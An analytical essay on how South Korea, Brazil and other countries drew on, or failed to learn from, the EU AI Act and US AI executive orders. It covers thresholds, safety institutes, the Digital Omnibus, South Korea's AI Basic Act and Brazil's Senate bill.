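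The Omnibus also changed some of the rules. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer brings a product into the high-risk category. It moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's machinery law, which must set a comparable level of protection. It extended some of the concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones. But it also tightened the Act by banning sexual deepfakes. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Parliament and the Council added this ban and resisted some of the Commission's simplifications.

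Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time, with changes that are more cosmetic than real. The charge that the changes are cosmetic is largely right for listed uses such as hiring, because the core requirements will be much the same when they finally apply, but it is less fair for machinery. A foreign government cannot treat the postponement as proof that the high-risk duties failed, since nobody had yet had to comply with them.

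One amendment did follow from experience with a duty already in force. From February 2025, the Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. After consultations, the EU concluded that this duty burdened smaller firms in particular and did not suit every company. The new version requires companies to take measures that support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Later adopters could learn from this how burdensome the original duty was, but not whether the training had made anyone better at using AI.

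Evidence about the high-risk duties will probably arrive slowly even after December 2027. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Researchers who compare hiring tools in 2028 will therefore find many that the duties do not cover.

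### The American orders

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president cannot pass a general AI law by executive order, so Biden relied on existing powers, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023).

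The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to cover tests of whether the model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make biological weapons. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report them too. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

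This required developers only to inform the government, not to pass a test or obtain approval before releasing a model. The EU's rules for the most advanced models also require developers to reduce the risks they find.

The White House (2024) reported that by July 2024 federal agencies had completed all the tasks due within 270 days on schedule, and that Apple had joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments. A foreign official could conclude that a government can set up AI oversight quickly without new legislation. However, a count of completed tasks does not establish that any model had become safer.

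Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. Three days later, Trump signed Order 14179, which called for an action plan and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The speed of the reversal was the clearest result of the American experiment so far. A president can quickly issue or revoke an executive order, so a country that wants companies to invest in compliance has a reason to prefer a statute.

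The administration then turned to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and sought to deny some federal broadband money to states that had them. The order also called for a federal law to override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or the states' own use of AI.

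Federal policy later moved beyond deregulation. In mid-2026 Trump signed an order on voluntary government review of the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing over objections to the text, which he feared might reduce the American lead over China. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to possible future laws. A middle power would find it hard to copy because the most important companies are based elsewhere.

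### State laws as a newer model

Three US states have meanwhile passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reporting and creates an oversight office. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds annual independent audits starting in 2028.

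The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats these laws as a coordinated set because they share definitions, scope and core obligations, and argues that they bring American regulation closer to the AI Act. It also discusses a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would make their approach federal and require outside assessment, which it judges stricter than the EU's reliance on companies' own declarations.

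That comparison applies to only part of the European law. The state laws cover a few very large developers and do not regulate an ordinary company's hiring or credit-scoring software, so their closest European counterpart is the chapter on general-purpose models. The state laws show middle powers that a legislature can regulate the most advanced models without also adopting rules for high-risk uses in the rest of the economy.

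The Center expects developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as it says global companies did with the GDPR. Frankenreiter's results for American websites cast doubt on that precedent, but the prediction is more plausible for AI models. A company that has tested and documented a model for regulators in California does not need to repeat that work for another state, and running a second, less thoroughly tested version would save little.

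The Center also credits Order 14365 with narrowing state laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. This is doubtful for Texas at least, because legislators there narrowed their bill before passing it in mid-2025, months before the order.

### Why safety institutes spread faster than statutes

Governments agreed more readily on a type of institution, the AI safety institute, than on a law. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Canada promised C$50 million for one in April 2024. At a second summit in Seoul the following month, the EU and ten countries, including South Korea, Canada and Australia, agreed to cooperate through such bodies. Canada opened its institute on 12 November 2024 and South Korea on 27 November.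 Australia announced its own a year later, on 25 November 2025.

Canada and South Korea had opened institutes within about a year of the British announcement. By then, Canada had spent more than two years on an AI bill that it never passed. The contrast was sharper in Australia, where the government announced its institute one week before it dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails.

An institute is easier to adopt than a statute, which creates obligations that somebody must enforce. A government can usually set up an institute within an existing agency, without passing new legislation. It costs little compared with other technology programmes and places no duties on companies, so nobody has much reason to lobby against it. Membership of an international network also gives a small institute access to the methods and test results of larger ones.

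The speed of adoption suggests imitation more than learning. When Canada committed its money, the British institute was five months old and had published little. The British and American institutes published their first joint test of a model before its release on 19 November 2024, a week after Canada's institute opened. Officials could see that the British institute had recruited researchers and gained access to some companies' models, which is evidence that the design was feasible, but they had almost no evidence on whether its tests reduced any risk.

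The original institutes also changed soon after other countries had copied them. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in its institute's name. Both institutes survived, and the American one outlasted the executive order that Biden had signed two days before the institute was announced.

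### What each country could have known

The four countries made their main decisions at the following points in the European and American record.

| Decision | What officials could observe | What had not yet happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022: Canada's government introduces its AI bill | The Commission's proposal and 14 months of argument over it | Agreement on the EU text; rules for general-purpose models; Order 14110 |
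| September 2024: Australia's government proposes mandatory guardrails | The final AI Act; agencies' reports of progress under Order 14110 | The first EU duties |
| December 2024: Brazil's Senate and South Korea's National Assembly pass their bills | The same, and the election of a US president who had promised to revoke the order | The first EU duties; the revocation; the first deadline for EU standards |
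| January 2025: Canada's bill lapses at the end of the parliamentary session | The same | The same |
| December 2025: Australia's government drops its guardrails | Ten months of EU bans; four months of duties on general-purpose models; two missed deadlines for standards; the Omnibus proposal; the end of Order 14110; California's SB 53 | The start of EU enforcement; adoption of the Omnibus; any high-risk duties |

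The late adopters in the table had drafts and lobbying to learn from, but almost no evidence on outcomes. Brazil and South Korea voted before the standards bodies had missed a deadline. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law on 26 December 2024, 38 days before the first European duty applied and more than three months before the first missed deadline. Its legislators had the full text of the AI Act and a long record of the disputes behind it. Of the four countries, only Australia had seen the missed deadlines when it made the decision listed in the table, in December 2025. The Omnibus proposal was then 13 days old.

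Officials had other evidence, but little of it concerned results. By late 2025 they could see that large developers were willing to work with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with those rules, and it says that most of the relevant providers signed. But the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so the signatures are little evidence of how companies behave when they can be fined.

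Some governments may also have overlooked experience outside Europe and the United States. According to the University of Turku, China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI in 2022 and 2023. When Brazil and South Korea voted, these rules had been in operation for at least a year, longer than the AI Act. But they would have been hard to learn from, because Chinese regulators work without the independent courts and open criticism that help outsiders judge whether a rule works.

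Countries that have already legislated can still use later evidence when they amend their laws. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화*, a ZDNet Korea report on the start of European enforcement, Lee and Nam (2026) quote Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University. Choi expects little immediate effect in South Korea but thinks its government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises its rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI. South Korean officials can observe European deepfake rules that have applied since August 2026, but the closest European duties for high-impact AI do not start until December 2027.

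## South Korea's lighter comprehensive law

South Korea was the second jurisdiction to adopt a comprehensive AI law, after the EU, but the first to apply one in full. Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, more than 22 months before the EU's high-risk duties are due to start.

### From the first bills to the vote

The South Korean government put a basic AI law on its agenda in December 2019, before the EU had proposed one. Its strategy at the time was to allow new uses of AI first and regulate them later. The fullest account of what followed is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), a law review article by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. Park opposed the European model from the start and later worked on proposals to amend the Korean law. The article is partly his case against the law, though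 much of it draws on official documents.

After the European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the leaders of South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT asked experts for advice. Park told them not to follow the proposal, arguing that applying the same duties to every use would impose fairness rules on systems whose main danger is physical, and safety rules on systems that mainly affect people's rights. On 1 July 2021, 23 legislators introduced a bill on promoting AI and building trust in it.

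The National Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024 received eleven such bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. Civil-society groups attacked its principle of allowing first and regulating later. The National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. The next Assembly received another 19 bills by Park's count, and its science committee merged them on 26 November 2024 after dropping the disputed principle. In December the chairman of the legislation committee argued for passing the bill at once and amending any unfinished parts later. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*, Lee Na-yeon's (2026) ZDNet Korea report on later plans to amend the law.

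Domestic opposition to the first merged bill delayed South Korea's law. The country was not waiting to learn from Europe, since the ministry pressed for speed throughout and legislators wanted credit for acting early. Because the law did not pass in early 2023, the drafters could include an article on very large models that follows the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024.

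Park describes the choice of a general law as emulation and attributes it to domestic interests. A law covering every industry gave the science ministry authority that sector-specific rules would have left with other ministries. Civil-society groups and progressive legislators wanted European-style safeguards, and the ministry needed their support to pass the industry-promotion measures it cared about most. None of these motives depends on evidence that the European rules worked. The EU had offered a reward for South Korea's privacy reforms, but it offered none for a similar AI law. Park partly infers the ministry's motives, but the first bill followed the Commission's proposal quickly, which fits copying better than learning.

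### Why the law says "high-impact"

The heaviest duties for particular uses apply to high-impact AI, South Korea's counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. Lee Hae-min, a legislator who had worked at Google, proposed the term and explained it to reporters on 28 November 2024, two days after the committee merged the bills. In the Asia Business Daily interview *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee argued that duties centred on a service's makers and users could miss other people it affects, such as a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model. Lee conceded that "high-impact" and "high-risk" cover much the same industries, but said that "impact" draws attention to the people affected.

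Park traces the term to Canada's AI bill, which used similar wording and, in Park's view, was a serious influence on the Korean law. Both accounts may be true. If Park is right, South Korea took its central term from a bill that lapsed on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the National Assembly voted on the Korean law.

Lee Hae-min also told reporters why South Korea's law should be lighter than Europe's. Lee said that Europe had introduced many regulatory laws, beginning with the GDPR, and was now asking why it had no large technology companies. The United States had promoted industry first and added rules later. South Korea was "about three years behind", so Lee thought its law should fall between the two. This is the clearest statement by a Korean legislator of what the country had learned from others. But Lee was drawing on the general record of European and American technology policy,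 since none of the AI Act's duties yet applied, and did not explain why any particular duty should be lighter.

Civil-society groups objected that the bill banned no uses of AI. Lee Hae-min replied, "You cannot regulate imagination", and said that later laws for particular fields could add detail. That answer is fair for speculative dangers but weaker for some practices the EU had banned, such as building face databases from scraped photographs, which companies had already done.

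### The duties and their European counterparts

The law classes an AI system as high-impact if it may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in one of the areas the law lists. These include hiring, loan decisions, medical devices, energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, school assessment and decisions by public bodies. The government can add others by decree.

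Before launch, a company must check whether its product is high-impact, and it may ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan and measures to protect users. It must also arrange human oversight and keep records showing what it did. Finally, it needs a plan for explaining the system's results, as far as the technology allows, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data.

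These duties broadly resemble the European ones. But the AI Act also sets requirements for data quality, automatic logging, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, a table by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The larger difference is that the Korean duties include nothing like the EU's conformity assessment, which must be done before sale and, for some products, by an outside body.

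| Subject | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine | None |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment, by an outside body for some products | The company's own review, with optional confirmation by the ministry |
| Assessment of effects on basic rights | Compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk AI | Encouraged |
| Division of duties | Separate duties for developers, distributors and business users | One category of "AI business operator" |
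| Training compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with two further conditions |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about US$20,000) |

The Korean law uses public purchasing to encourage companies to assess their products' effects on rights. Companies only have to "endeavor" to do so, but public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must prioritize products that have been assessed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this incentive as relatively novel.

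South Korea requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a product uses it and to label the output. If sounds, images or videos are hard to distinguish from real ones, the notice must be clear, though artists may place it where it does not spoil the work. The EU divides this task between developers, who must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic content, and those who use the systems, who must label deepfakes. The Korean duty covers businesses that offer AI but not the individuals who use their tools, and Park believes those individuals create most deepfakes.

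Operators of very large AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the ministry. These duties resemble the EU's rules for the most advanced models. The Korean law has no equivalent of the EU's lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models.

Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they pass any of several thresholds, such as an average of one million Korean users in the last quarter of the year. Companies can face a fine for failing to appoint one, failing to tell users about AI, or disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its risk management plan would first be ordered to correct the problem, and fined only if it ignored the order.

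South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for a large company. The EU's fixed maximum is about two thousand times as large. However, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a practice that breaks the law, which could cost a popular service far more than the fine.

### Where the compute threshold came from

The National Assembly required extra safety measures for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation but left the number to a decree. The two obvious precedents were President Biden's order of October 2023, which used 10^26 operations, and the AI Act, which used 10^25. The ministry chose 10^26 in its first draft of September 2025 and kept it in the final decree of January 2026.

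South Korea therefore chose the figure from an order that President Trump had already revoked, rather than the one companies had to follow in Europe. Officials had little evidence about how well either figure worked. Park also sees partial inspiration in California's SB 1047, a bill on advanced models that the governor vetoed. Its successor, SB 53, became law in autumn 2025.

The higher figure suited South Korean developers. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached it, and probably only a few American models had. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but stay below the Korean threshold.

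South Korea's safety duties apply only if a system crosses the compute threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. This design spares domestic companies but covers leading foreign ones, so competitive interests explain it at least as well as lessons from earlier laws do.

The law's threshold is for the "cumulative amount of computation," meaning the total number of calculations in training. Some accounts mistake it for a speed. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes it as a capability of 10^26 operations per second. That speed would be a million times the capacity at which Biden's order required owners to report computing clusters. People confuse the two measures because the abbreviations for a number of operations and for operations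 per second are almost the same.

Park thinks the government should reconsider the threshold for a different reason. The threshold counts only the computation used in training, but newer models gain much of their ability from computation they perform while answering a question.

### How the ministry reworked the law by decree

The Assembly's version had drafting problems that the ministry tried to solve without a new vote. One was the category of "AI business operator". The law divides it into businesses that develop and provide AI and businesses that offer products or services using it, but gives both the same duties. Lawyers had generally taken the second group to include what the EU calls deployers, businesses that use an AI system in their own work. Another was that the law mostly protects "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service, whereas the EU's AI Act protects the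 people a system affects, whether or not they are customers.

If deployers had duties, the law would reach companies in every industry. To prevent this, the ministry's guidelines emphasize the word "provides". A company that only uses AI internally does not provide it, so the guidelines treat it as a user, whom the law protects, rather than an operator with duties.

Park illustrates the result with a hiring tool that a developer builds, a startup resells, and a company uses to choose among applicants. The AI Act gives the developer and the hiring company duties that protect the applicants, while the Korean guidelines give the developer and the startup duties that protect the hiring company. The applicants are not users, and the only provision written for them is the impact assessment, which is voluntary. Lee Hae-min had chosen the term "high-impact" so that the law would take account of people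 like them.

The guidelines also recommend considering affected people in some circumstances, so it is unclear whom a company must protect. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks a judge could reasonably decide that deployers have duties after all.

The same reading increased the burden on resellers. In the EU, distributors have fairly simple duties, such as checking that a product carries its conformity mark. In South Korea, a startup that resells a hiring tool has to plan for human oversight and monitor how the tool performs, even though it may have no access to the company using it. Park attributes the focus on users partly to the ministry's history. Its AI division grew out of a telecommunications regulator, and protecting customers makes sense when a network operator has power over them, but a startup has no such power over a large employer.

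The ministry also narrowed the high-impact category. Its guidelines cover hiring only if it is fully automated, so a tool that ranks applicants for a human recruiter is often not covered. The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sectors' laws. The EU made a comparable change for machinery in July 2026, six months after the Korean decree. The ministry acknowledged that few current uses count as high-impact, apart from cars that can drive without human help, and said the rules were meant for future risks.

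Two overlapping paragraphs on labelling in the law also needed fixing. They required companies to notify users, who usually know that they are using a generative tool, but did not mention other people who might later see the result. Under the decree and guidelines, a logo or short text is enough while content stays inside the service. When a user downloads or shares it, it needs a mark that people or machines can read, and a machine-readable mark must come with at least one visible or audible notice. Deepfakes need a mark that people can perceive. These marks can inform people other than the user, though anyone can crop a visible mark out of a picture.

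Some evidence suggests that the ministry watched Europe while it did this work. For its guide to high-impact duties, it drew on the AI Act, a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a Korean technical guide. In its guide to impact assessments, it promised to revise the Korean version to be compatible with the EU's template once that was published. The promise involved no judgement about whether such assessments work.

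South Korea's law does not separate the duties of developers, distributors and deployers, which is evidence that its drafters did not learn carefully from the EU's AI Act. The Act's text shows how to divide these duties, and the drafters could read it before they voted. The ministry then had to rebuild the division through interpretation. Park concludes that a lighter law still has to state clearly who must protect whom. South Korea could have avoided this mistake by reading the Act more closely, without waiting for any results.

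### The fine-free period

Companies soon asked for more time. In April 2025 a group of legislators proposed postponing the law by three years, but the science committee did not support them, and in July the ministry denied that it had decided to defer the law. In September the National Human Rights Commission objected to postponing it. That month the ministry said in a draft decree that it might allow a grace period after the law took effect, and in a new version on 12 November it promised at least a year without fines. The ministry also suspended investigations for that period, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses.

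The grace period is the clearest candidate for learning in South Korea's law. Lee's Stimson paper attributes it partly to companies' requests and partly to delays in the EU, which occurred even though the EU had a longer, phased timetable. If that is right, South Korea changed its policy partly because of evidence from a foreign law, although that evidence concerned preparation for the law rather than its results.

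The dates support part of this explanation. When the ministry first mentioned a grace period, the European standards bodies had already missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and Korean officials could have learned from that. But the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November, a week after the Korean draft had promised at least a year without fines, so the European postponement itself cannot have caused the Korean decision.

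South Korea also had enough domestic reasons to delay fines. The ministry had planned to publish its draft decree by the end of June 2025 but was more than two months late. It issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the law took effect, and the guidelines the next day. Fining companies immediately for breaking such new rules would have been hard to defend.

In its AI Action Plan, the government admits that developers should have had enough time between the final rules and the start date. According to the passage that Park translates, officials considered deferring the law but settled for amending it later, partly because deferral required consulting the Assembly. The passage does not mention European delays, and the Stimson paper cites no Korean official who gave them as a reason, so it is plausible but unproven that Korea learned from Europe.

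The EU postponed its high-risk duties, whereas South Korea let its duties apply but suspended the penalties. Companies therefore had to work out what the law meant for their products, and the ministry could see where they had difficulty. By September 2026 its support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, an Electronic Times report on continuing confusion. The queries help show which parts of the text are unclear, though not whether the labels prevent deception. South Korea has at least begun to gain experience that the EU will not have for its high-risk duties until 2028.

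In a much-quoted survey published in December 2025, Startup Alliance, a South Korean organisation that supports startups, found that 98 per cent of 101 local AI startups did not feel ready to comply. The ministry had already promised the fine-free period by then, so the published figure cannot have prompted it.

The survey is also weak evidence that the law was too strict. The startups reported how ready they felt while the decree was still a draft, and nobody could fully prepare for unfinished rules. The figure does not measure their compliance costs or how many of them sold high-impact AI.

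### Criticism from both sides

Civil-society groups think the law has little substance. When it took effect, four of them issued a statement that said it took no account of citizens' safety and human rights. The Stimson paper uses xAI's chatbot Grok as an example. In January 2026, Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image, and xAI would risk a fine of at most 30 million won for leaving it out, but neither the label nor the fine would help the victim much. Since a 2024 amendment, a separate law on sexual violence has punished people who make such images with up to seven years in prison, whether or not they meant to distribute them. South Korean law therefore does less to hold the company that supplies the tool accountable than the person who misuses it.

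Other doubts concern decisions about individuals. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, Kim (2026) reports on a November 2026 seminar in Seoul where the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Kang said the law's wording would allow the bank to argue that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties as an operator, but did not say that the law exempts such banks. A bank that took this position might not tell applicants that AI had assessed them, which would make it hard for them to contest the result.

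At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said the law does too little to provide redress for victims or to divide responsibility between developers and operators. Jeong also warned against adding duties before the government had assessed their effects.

Businesses object to the law's burden and uncertainty. It makes little allowance for company size, and a startup without lawyers has to interpret the same terms as a large platform. Kang listed questions that remained open ten months after the law took effect, including whether insurance pricing counted as high-impact and how much weight a loan officer had to give an AI score before the system qualified.

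In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, asked for 19 changes. Park Dong-hae's Busan Ilbo report *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) describes one of its complaints, that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as services for customers. Kang had the opposite fear, that the law might not cover internal AI, and both concerns arise from the same unclear definition of an operator.

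The ministry has answered businesses by describing the law as "minimum necessary regulation" and pointing to its support for training data, data centres and small companies. Legislators say that 80 to 90 per cent of the law concerns promotion. The ministry has also offered the guidelines, the support desk and the year without fines. In the wider debate over the high-impact rules, it says that they prepare for future risks and cover few systems today. That may reassure companies, but it largely supports the civil-society groups' argument that the law offers too little protection now.

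Civil-society groups have the stronger criticism for 2026. With few systems in the high-impact category, no fines and little protection for job or loan applicants, the law has mainly required companies to disclose and label AI. Businesses have a better case that the rules are unclear than that they are strict. Startups that resell other companies' systems are an exception, because the guidelines give them work that a deployer could do better.

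### Amendments and plans after January 2027

The amendments adopted so far have mostly promoted AI or widened access to it. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when they buy, and new provisions have covered government support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another amendment, passed in October, requires organisations to make training data from government projects available through a public platform called AI Hub, Lee Kyung-tae reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) for the news agency Newspim. Neither amendment settles who counts as an operator or which uses are high-impact.

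Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the law between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to the iNews24 report *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (Ahn, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling.

Two of the bills would move the law closer to the EU's. One would divide labelling between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add visible ones. The other would add decisions about workers' tasks and placement to the high-impact category, where hiring is the only employment decision now listed. The EU's AI Act already covers the management of workers.

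The government plans similar changes. In its AI Action Plan, it told the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" as the object of protection and to divide duties clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in March 2026, with sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began drafting in September, and the ministry aimed to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year. Lee Na-yeon quotes an official involved as saying that the group might offer alternative versions of an article where opinions were sharply divided.

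If the Assembly adopts these changes, South Korea will restore distinctions that its drafters could have taken from the European text in 2024. But the government would be learning mainly from problems with its own law, and less from Europe.

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy under the president, adopted principles for future legislation. Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, reports that under these principles ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. Defence is an exception because the AI Basic Act does not cover it. The committee also allowed for rapid legislation if misuse of AI endangers lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. Legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170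 in the previous Assembly's four years.

The start date for fines is still undecided. The ministry promised at least a year without fines, so the earliest possible date is 22 January 2027. In July 2026 the Stimson paper treated an extension as a real possibility and argued instead for phased enforcement with higher fines. The amendment plans of September and November dealt with the law's content and set no date for penalties. From 28 February 2027, a separate law on public administration will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments, which the AI Basic Act only encourages companies to do.

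## Brazil's bill and its European model

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, sixteen days before South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The Brazilian bill is stricter than the Korean law and closer to the EU's. Unlike either law, it also requires payment to authors whose work is used to train AI. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had not voted on the bill by late November 2026.

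### From principles to levels of risk

Brazil's first attempt at an AI law owed little to the EU. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020, a brief text of principles and guidelines with no list of high-risk uses. The bill drew on recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, according to *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, a law firm note (Palhares and Villela, 2023). Much of the private sector wanted a law of this kind, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli are well informed but not neutral, because their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the later draft and campaigned for it.

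The Senate did not vote on the Chamber's text. On 17 February 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists whose task, according to its final report (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*), was to draft a replacement for that bill and two others. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. The other members, listed in the closing speech (Senado Federal, *Discurso Comissão de Juristas*, 2022), included Danilo Doneda and Bruno Bioni, specialists in data protection, Miriam Wimmer, a director of the data protection authority, and Cláudia Lima Marques, a scholar of consumer law. Much of what is Brazilian in the bill comes from data protection and consumer law.

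The commission asked the Senate's research staff for a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries, and it held an international seminar in June 2022. Its public hearings that spring covered bias, explanations, human intervention and enforcement. One panel discussed grading systems by risk and deciding which risks were unacceptable, according to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), a transcript of the commission's last meeting. The European Commission had organised its 2021 proposal the same way.

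The European model was the most influential of these. According to a Senado Federal transcript, a speaker at a later hearing said that Brazilians generally used the EU as their benchmark for AI regulation and that the jurists' report was explicit about this. A critical commentary republished by the news site RedeGN asked whether Brazil would write a coherent law for its own circumstances or once more produce a makeshift tropical version of a European experiment.

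The jurists delivered their draft on 6 December 2022, the day the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on the AI Act. The jurists could study the European proposal and the objections to it, but nobody had yet complied with its rules. Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and in August the Senate created a committee to examine it, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur.

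### Bans and high-risk uses

ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a comparison by a Brazilian research institute, describes the bill and the AI Act as similar in structure, though it had to adjust its categories to compare them. The main differences between the AI Act and the Senate's text are these:

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine | Seven |
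| High-risk uses | A list, plus AI in certain regulated products | One list, which regulators can extend |
| Rights of people affected | Explanation of some high-risk decisions; complaint to an authority | Information and non-discrimination for all systems; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk ones |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | Voluntary self-assessment of risk |
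| Assessment of effects on basic rights | Compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk AI | Compulsory for high-risk AI, with duties for developers and users |
| Regulator | National authorities, with the European Commission supervising general-purpose models | Sector regulators, with a coordinating authority where no sector regulator exists |
| Liability for harm | Left to other laws | Existing consumer and civil law, with easier proof for victims |
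| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | R$50 million (about €8 million) or 2 per cent of revenue in Brazil |

Brazil's bill calls its banned category "excessive risk". Like the EU's AI Act, it bans systems that manipulate people into harming themselves and systems that exploit their vulnerabilities. Zanatta and Rielli think this would cover a chatbot that plays a character and encourages a user to do something dangerous. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, whereas the AI Act does not apply to military uses.

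Brazil's ban on social scoring seems to follow an early European draft. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and the final AI Act extended the ban to companies. The Brazilian Senate's text covers only public authorities, although senators voted on it five months after the EU published the final version. Perhaps the jurists who drafted the bill worked from the 2021 proposal and nobody revisited the point, which is a simpler explanation than a deliberate choice to leave companies out.

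The Brazilian Senate's text also prohibits AI systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. The EU added a comparable ban only later, through the Digital Omnibus.

The bill gives the police more freedom than the EU law does. It bans identifying people in public places in real time by face or other bodily features, except for several purposes, including carrying out arrest warrants and recapturing escaped defendants. The EU's exceptions for suspects cover only listed serious crimes. Data Privacy Brasil opposed the Brazilian provision throughout 2024. The bill also treats emotion recognition as high-risk, even in workplaces and schools, where the EU bans it.

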